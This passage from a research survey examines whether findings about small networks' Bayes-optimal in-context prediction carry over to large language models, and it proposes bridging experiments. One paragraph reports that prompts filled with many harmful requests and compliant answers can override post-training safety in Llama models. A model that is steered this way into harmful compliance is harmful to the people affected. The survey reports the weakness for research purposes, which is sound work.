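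They then tried to suppress four of the five sources. When they fine-tuned the networks on sequences from the remaining source, the fitted prior shifted abruptly after enough training, and larger networks needed more training. Heavier fine-tuning also lowered the probabilities the networks gave to typical symbols from the suppressed sources, so it changed more than the prior. A second method, which trains a network to prefer one output over another, disturbed how the networks modeled even the favored source, and all four formulas fit worse as this training continued.

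The large-scale test used seven post-trained Gemma and Llama models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and prompts filled with examples of reasoning questions, personality statements or harmful requests with compliant answers. The Bayesian law's average error was 16.3%, compared with 16.0% for a logistic curve and 16.8% for a power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, but the logistic curve's small advantage over the Bayesian law was. The general shape carried over to these models, but the fits do not favor the Bayesian explanation over the alternatives.

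Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. Post-training lowered the fitted prior of the harmful behaviors, but with enough examples the fitted posterior still rose close to its maximum. The small networks behaved similarly after light fine-tuning. Other researchers had already shown that long prompts full of bad examples can undo safety training, so the law explains a known weakness more than it predicts a new one. The conclusion that post-training changes priors and leaves knowledge intact also depends on the law, and a logistic curve without a prior fits the data just as well. Arora and colleagues accept this and do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

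### Why rankings carry over more easily

Most of these forecasts concerned rankings or the shapes of curves. A simple model shows why rankings might survive a change of setting. Suppose that architecture $A$ scores $a_A+b_s+c_{A,s}$ in setting $s$, where $a_A$ is its general quality, $b_s$ the ease of the setting and $c_{A,s}$ how well the two suit each other. The difference between architectures $A$ and $B$ is then

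$$(a_A-a_B)+(c_{A,s}-c_{B,s}).$$

The ease of the setting cancels, even if artificial sequences and web text are very different. The ranking carries over unless the second bracket outweighs the first, which is less likely for two versions of one design than for unrelated designs. This fits the pattern Poli and colleagues found. For the LSTM, the second bracket was large.

The small tasks did not predict absolute levels of performance in larger models. Canon layers at least doubled the length of the chains that small networks could follow, but their gain of about one point on benchmarks could not be calculated from that result. Similarly, Arora and colleagues had to refit the parameters of their law for every large model.

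An explanation that holds for a small model may not hold for a larger one, even if the effect persists. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares 3-billion-parameter language models trained with and without a first phase on artificial data. After 100 billion tokens of text, the models with that phase scored higher on seven of ten benchmarks. The benefit therefore persists at this size, but according to the title, the natural explanation that the artificial data teach the model something about grammar is wrong.

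Finally, we can learn little about the gap to Bayes from these successes. Poli and colleagues measured accuracy, and most of the playground tasks are scored the same way. When the input determines the answer, the Bayes-optimal predictor gives that answer a probability of 1, so a network with no gap must have perfect accuracy, but a network with perfect accuracy can still have a gap. A network that gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 and another that gives it 0.99 are both correct, but their losses are 0.97 and 0.01 bits. Lano does compare whole distributions, but none of the predictions that Allen-Zhu checked at scale depends on it alone. Arora and colleagues knew their sources exactly but fitted curves to the networks' predictions instead of measuring their distance from the optimal ones. None of these studies tested whether the architecture with the smaller gap to Bayes on a solvable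 problem also makes the better language model.

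## Designing studies that link small and large models

A bridging study tests whether a small-model result holds in a larger or more natural setting. A small solvable experiment differs from a frontier model in several ways, so if their results disagree, a direct comparison cannot show which difference is responsible. Experimenters can learn more by starting from the small experiment and changing one thing at a time.

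| Change | Assumption under test | Result that would count against it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger networks, same problem | Size does not matter | The gap to Bayes changes with size, after tuning at each size | Whether networks trained on text behave the same way |
| Finite pools, mixtures or drifting sources | The result does not depend on a tidy source family | Networks stop matching the optimum for the new sources | Whether web text resembles any of these sources |
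| Solvable sequences planted in training text | Networks still learn the problem alongside text | The gap stays large at a dose that is enough without text | Whether text alone would teach the skill |
| Same sequences given to pretrained models | Pretraining on text produces the skill | Forecasts stay far from the optimum, even after fine-tuning on the source family | Which part of pretraining is responsible |
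| Same model before and after post-training | Post-training leaves the skill intact | The gap changes on identical inputs | Which stage of post-training changed it |
| Checkpoints and interventions in open models | Large models work the same way as small ones | Parts of the skill appear in another order, or edits do not move the forecast as predicted | Whether closed models do the same |

Changing one factor at a time can miss an effect that appears only when two factors change together, so the experimenter eventually has to test every combination of two factors' settings.

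### Larger networks and richer sources

The experimenter trains networks of several sizes, such as 4, 16, 64 and 256 million parameters, using the same sources and test sequences throughout and searching for a good learning rate at every size. The experimenter must also decide in advance how much training data each network gets. If every network gets the same number of sequences, the largest may be undertrained, but giving larger networks more data changes both network size and the amount of data. Running both versions at two of the sizes shows whether the choice matters. The problem also needs adjustable difficulty, because differences between sizes can't be measured once every network's gap is close to zero.

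In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) controlled what models of different sizes could learn from natural text. They filtered a web corpus down to 88 billion tokens at the level of American elementary schools, and trained models with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters on it. Each model had a control trained on unfiltered text with the same recipe. Nobody can compute an optimal predictor for this corpus, but the limits of its content are known, so researchers can test models on material inside or outside those limits.

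The larger models did better on elementary-grade mathematics problems and somewhat better on those from Grades 6 and 7. All three sizes did very badly on Grade 8 problems, so extra capacity did not make up for the missing data. Even with 1,024 attempts at each Grade 8 problem, LittleLearner solved fewer than half as many as its control.

Testing only the smallest models would also have misleadingly suggested that filtering the training text helps. With 0.6 billion parameters, the model trained on filtered text beat its control on elementary problems, but at larger sizes the two scored about the same.

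Sources can become more realistic and still have a computable optimum. Suppose that a coin keeps its bias from one toss to the next with probability 0.9, and otherwise gets a new bias drawn uniformly. The optimal predictor considers every possible time of the last change and applies Laplace's rule to the tosses since then:

$$P(\text{heads})=\sum_r w_r\,\frac{h_r+1}{r+2},$$

where $r$ is the number of tosses since the last change, $h_r$ the number of heads among them and $w_r$ the posterior probability of $r$. After two heads in a row, the forecast is 0.719, compared with 0.75 for a fixed coin. The language models that Gupta and colleagues tested also forgot old tosses, so their forecasts may be closer to this optimum than to Laplace's rule. Training small networks on coins with different rates of change would show which rate, if any, reproduces the forgetting.

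### Artificial training data, natural test data

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, used much richer sources. They trained a transformer-like network with 300 million parameters on 150 billion bytes of artificial data, with each sequence generated by a new random system. Each system has 8 to 32 variables that influence one another through random rules, with some noise. Eight of the variables determine the system's output byte at each step. The network never trained on text, but when they gave it Wikipedia text in six languages, with its parameters fixed, its loss fell from 8 bits per byte to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes of context.

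This shows that a network can learn to predict text in context without training on text. It is weaker evidence about how ordinary language models do so, because they train on text. Real text also influenced the experiment indirectly, since Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the settings of their generator by how well networks trained on its output predicted natural language. Nobody can compute the posterior over all these random systems, so even on the artificial data we don't know how far the networks' predictions are from Bayes-optimal.

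A simpler reference can still show roughly what the network learned. In one test, the network read a sequence that marks each whole number as prime or not prime. Near one million, its loss was 0.28 bits per number. A forecaster that knows only how common primes are there has a loss of 0.37 bits. Excluding even numbers lowers this to 0.30, and also excluding multiples of three lowers it to 0.25. The network therefore did slightly better than a forecaster that excludes only even numbers, but it had not fully exploited divisibility by three.

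### Solvable sequences inside natural text

An experimenter can also plant solvable sequences in a corpus of natural text, so that the network has to learn both. Researchers have already planted other material this way, mainly to study memorization.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained eight models, one for each combination of model size (1 or 8 billion parameters), training data (100 or 500 billion tokens) and planted texts (present or absent). They randomly chose how many times each planted text appeared, from 0 to 256, so differences in memorization between these doses are causal. The texts that never appeared are a control within the same model. Models memorized a text better when it made up a larger share of the corpus, so a password that appeared once was more at risk in the smaller corpus. For solvable sequences, the dose should be the number of fresh sequences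 from a source family, because repeated copies of one sequence mainly test memory.

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) fitted ten experiments into one training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Together, they changed 1.8% of the 210 billion training tokens. One experiment replaced 0.09% of the data with artificial school mathematics problems. The model became much better at such problems, and slightly better at problems with more steps than any in its training data.

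Doses this small can evidently matter, which is relevant to LittleLearner. When Li and colleagues searched their filtered corpus for 126 terms from higher grades, they also found matches in 0.09% of passages. A passage can mention a term without teaching it, but the small share alone is not a reason to ignore the leak.

Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated their training run at three other model sizes. The mathematical ability appeared in models with 546 million parameters or more, but not in one with 179 million. The smallest model may have lacked the capacity to learn both the problems and the text, or it may have needed to train on more of the problems. Training it on more of them, and separately on the problems alone, would help distinguish these explanations.

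Including several experiments in one training run takes less compute than running each separately, but the experiments may interfere with one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk checked for this by briefly training a partly trained model on each experiment's data and measuring the outcomes of all the others. They found no interference among their experiments, although the same check detected a known link between two sets of exam questions, where training on the answers to one raised accuracy on the other by 6.2 percentage points. A brief test could still miss interactions that build up slowly.

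Planted sequences should replace training text rather than add to it, because extra training lowers the loss by itself. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), for example, replaces a small share of early training text with snippets that repeat earlier tokens, forwards or backwards, and keeps total compute the same.

### The same tasks for small and pretrained models

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares small transformers trained from scratch with five pretrained models released between 2024 and early 2026. Both groups were given the same tasks, including finding the majority value in a list of bits, returning the item at a given position and checking whether a graph contains a given connection. The study mainly tested seven theories of what transformers can compute, none of which explained all the results, but it also shows how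 well the performance of small transformers predicts that of pretrained ones. Both groups attempted 17 types of task, and the table counts those they solved on long inputs.

| | Pretrained models solved it | Pretrained models did not |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformers learned it | 1 | 5 |
| Small transformers did not | 1 | 10 |

The pretrained models solved one of the six tasks that small transformers learned and one of the eleven that small transformers did not. This is a small sample, but it gives little reason to expect success at one scale to predict success at the other.

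However, this comparison changes much more than model size. The small transformers were trained on up to 65,536 examples of a single task. The pretrained models got a description and three solved examples, and had to answer without writing out their reasoning. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at the longest length tested. The small transformers' failures also depended on how they were trained. They could not learn to find a connection in a graph from final answers alone, but mostly succeeded when the question came first and the training data also labeled each connection as matching the question or not.

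The missing experiment is to fine-tune a pretrained model on the same examples that the small transformers received. On a solvable prediction problem, this would give the model a chance to learn the experimenter's prior. If its forecasts are close to optimal after fine-tuning, its earlier errors probably came from expecting other kinds of sequence. If they are still far from optimal after thorough tuning, a different prior is no longer a good explanation for the errors.

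A language model spreads probability over its whole vocabulary, including tokens that cannot occur in the problem. If it gives those tokens 3% of the probability, this alone adds 0.044 bits to its loss. Experimenters should report the loss both as measured and with the probabilities rescaled to the allowed tokens.

### Before and after post-training

An experimenter can isolate the effect of post-training by giving the same sequences to the released versions of a model from before and after this training. Chat formatting is a separate change, so the experimenter should test both versions with and without it.

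If post-training only makes forecasts more extreme, dividing their log-odds by a single constant, fitted on separate sequences, should correct them. For example, a constant of 2 turns a forecast of 0.90 into 0.75. If a gap remains after this correction, post-training has changed more than the model's confidence.

The effect of post-training can also depend on pretraining. Li and colleagues fine-tuned LittleLearner and its control on worked problems and then applied reinforcement learning. Both models improved on elementary mathematics, but the control improved far more on higher-grade problems. Including higher-grade problems in LittleLearner's reinforcement learning made no difference. Li and colleagues conclude that the pretraining data limited what post-training could achieve.

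That conclusion may be too strong, because LittleLearner got only elementary material during fine-tuning, while the control also got harder material. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so a model that almost never produces one has little to learn from. Fine-tuning LittleLearner on worked solutions from higher grades would be a fairer test of whether post-training can add a skill.

### Checkpoints and interventions

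Some developers release copies of a model from many points in training, so researchers can check whether its skills develop in the same order as in a small network. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with made-up words in *From Copying to Composition*. In one prompt, "big" adds the ending -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. After seeing "zud-or-um" for one big zud, the model has to give the word for many big wugs. A model that applies the definitions should answer "wug-or-nak", while one that copies the closest example would answer "wug-or-um". Yang and colleagues blocked the model's attention either to the ending in that example or to the word "many", and measured which block changed its preference between the two answers more.

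In the language model OLMo-2-7B, the word "many" became more influential than the example somewhere between 336 and 630 billion training tokens. Accuracy rose above chance only after about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model could write the correct form without a list of options only after about 3.6 trillion. When Yang and colleagues instead fine-tuned a model directly on the task, the shift in influence came at the same time as the rise in accuracy or after it.

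Small networks, which usually train directly on the task, may learn the parts of a skill in a different order from a language model even if both end up with the same skill. But the evidence on order is limited. Only four of sixteen other series of checkpoints ended clearly above chance, and two of those four met all the criteria for the order seen in OLMo-2-7B.

Yang and colleagues also continued training partly trained models. The models learned to form the missing word from artificial documents that defined endings and then asked for them, but not from natural passages that defined a term and later used it. Exercises based on real documents helped models follow prompts that give labels new meanings, but did not improve performance on the word endings. A network that learns a planted problem may likewise have learned to solve it only in the format used in training, so the experimenter should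 also test the network in other formats.

Researchers who have the weights can apply the belief edits used on small networks at each checkpoint. They would change the model's belief about the source and compare its new forecast with the exact one.

### A worked plan, as an illustration

The following is a hypothetical plan for testing the claim that a transformer with 1 billion parameters learns to predict Markov chains almost optimally when such chains make up 0.1% of its training text.

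Each planted document is a chain of 256 symbols from an alphabet of eight. The program picks the first symbol uniformly and draws new transition probabilities for every document, with all probability vectors equally likely, so the Bayes-optimal forecast is exactly the add-one rule. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, a share of 0.1% is about 390,000 chains.

**Prediction.** Over the last 128 symbols of new chains, the average gap to Bayes is below 0.01 bits per symbol. A forecaster who knows the transition probabilities has a loss of about 2.5 bits, and one who gives the eight symbols equal probability has a loss of 3 bits, so the tolerance is about 2% of the difference between them.

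**Sizes and data.** The plan combines two sizes with two kinds of training data.

| Parameters | Trained on chains only | Trained on chains and text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Repeats the small experiment | Adds text |
| 1 billion | Adds size | Tests the claim |

All four conditions use the same chains. The experimenter tunes the learning rate in each condition on separate chains, then trains three networks from different starting points. The runs on chains alone take about a thousandth as much compute as the runs with text at the same size.

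The experimenter trains two control networks, each with a billion parameters. The first trains on text without any chains, which shows how much a network learns from ordinary text alone. The second trains on text with chains whose symbols are in shuffled order, so it can learn the format but not the transitions. The experimenter also tests every network on chains written in symbols that never appeared in the planted documents.

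**Sample size.** The number of test sequences needed to detect an average gap of $\delta$ with 80% power at the 5% level is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the loss difference across sequences. For a gap of 0.01 bits, this is about 78,000 independent sequences if $\sigma$ is 1 bit. If pairing the network and the optimal predictor on the same sequences reduces $\sigma$ to 0.1, about 780 are enough. A pilot study should measure $\sigma$. The formula counts sequences and not symbols, because errors within a sequence are related.

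To support the claim that the gap is small, the experimenter should check whether the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap lies below 0.01 bits, because failing to detect a gap does not show that it is small. If the true gap is zero, the same 780 sequences give an 80% chance that the interval will lie below that threshold.

**Decision rule.** The experimenter writes down the following rule before training begins.

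- The claim passes if the interval lies entirely below 0.01 bits in all three billion-parameter runs with text.
- The claim fails for this recipe if the interval lies entirely above 0.01 bits in all three.
- Any other result is undecided.

The other conditions help explain a failure. If the billion-parameter networks fail even on chains alone, the training recipe is the likely problem. If both sizes succeed on chains alone but fail with text, the text or the low dose is probably responsible. If only the large networks with text fail, the failure depends on size and text together.

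Three successful runs would still show with 95% confidence only that the recipe's success rate is above 37%, however many sequences the experimenter tests.

### From loss to useful skills

A plan like this can show how the gap to Bayes changes with network size, up to the largest network tested. To check whether the trend continues, the experimenter can fit a curve to the results from the smaller networks and publish a prediction for the largest before training it. But predicting performance on a practical task also requires predicting the task score from the loss, which often fails.

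In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 language tasks from an earlier study of scaling. As pretraining loss fell, scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend. The results also depended on details of the setup. Measuring the loss on different text could reverse which of two training corpora looked better for a task, and one set of common-sense questions showed a clear trend in one study but not in another.

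The 39% figure may underestimate how many tasks are predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho describe a task that seemed to have no trend because one study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. They also expect that better methods might make the laws more reliable. For now, researchers have to check the trend for each task and setup.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, find that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on how the probability of the right answer compares with the probabilities of a few particular wrong ones. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.40 and one wrong answer 0.35, while a larger model gives them 0.45 and 0.50. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer, 1.15 bits instead of 1.32, but it chooses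 the wrong answer. Researchers can avoid some of this problem by reporting the probability of the right answer along with accuracy.

### What outsiders can test at the frontier

Most of these experiments require access that developers of closed models do not give. Without the weights, outsiders cannot edit a belief or compare checkpoints. If the training data are secret, they cannot tell whether a model was trained on the problem. Altabaa and colleagues prompted their five pretrained models for a structured answer and scored whether it was right. This measures accuracy, but measuring the gap to Bayes requires the probabilities of the possible next tokens.

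If an interface lets users sample at the model's own probabilities, they can estimate a forecast by asking for the next symbol many times. With $N$ samples and $k$ possible symbols, sampling error alone adds roughly

$$\frac{k-1}{2N\ln 2}\text{ bits}$$

to the estimated gap. For the eight-symbol chains in the plan, it takes about 500 samples per forecast to reduce this to 0.01 bits. With 128 forecasts in each of 780 sequences, that is about 50 million samples.

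The Brier score is an alternative that needs only two independent samples per forecast for an unbiased estimate. It adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome, counting the symbol that appeared as 1 and the others as 0. The Bayes-optimal predictor also has the lowest expected Brier score. The score is not in bits, and the estimate is noisy, but over many sequences it can show whether a closed model's forecasts are close to optimal.

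Secret training data are a harder problem, but developers could help without releasing everything. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open language model whose developers planted random token sequences and invented personal information in its training data, and published the planted data. The developer of a closed model could plant solvable sequences in the same way and publish the source family and the number of sequences. Outsiders could then test the model knowing how many of these sequences its training data contained.
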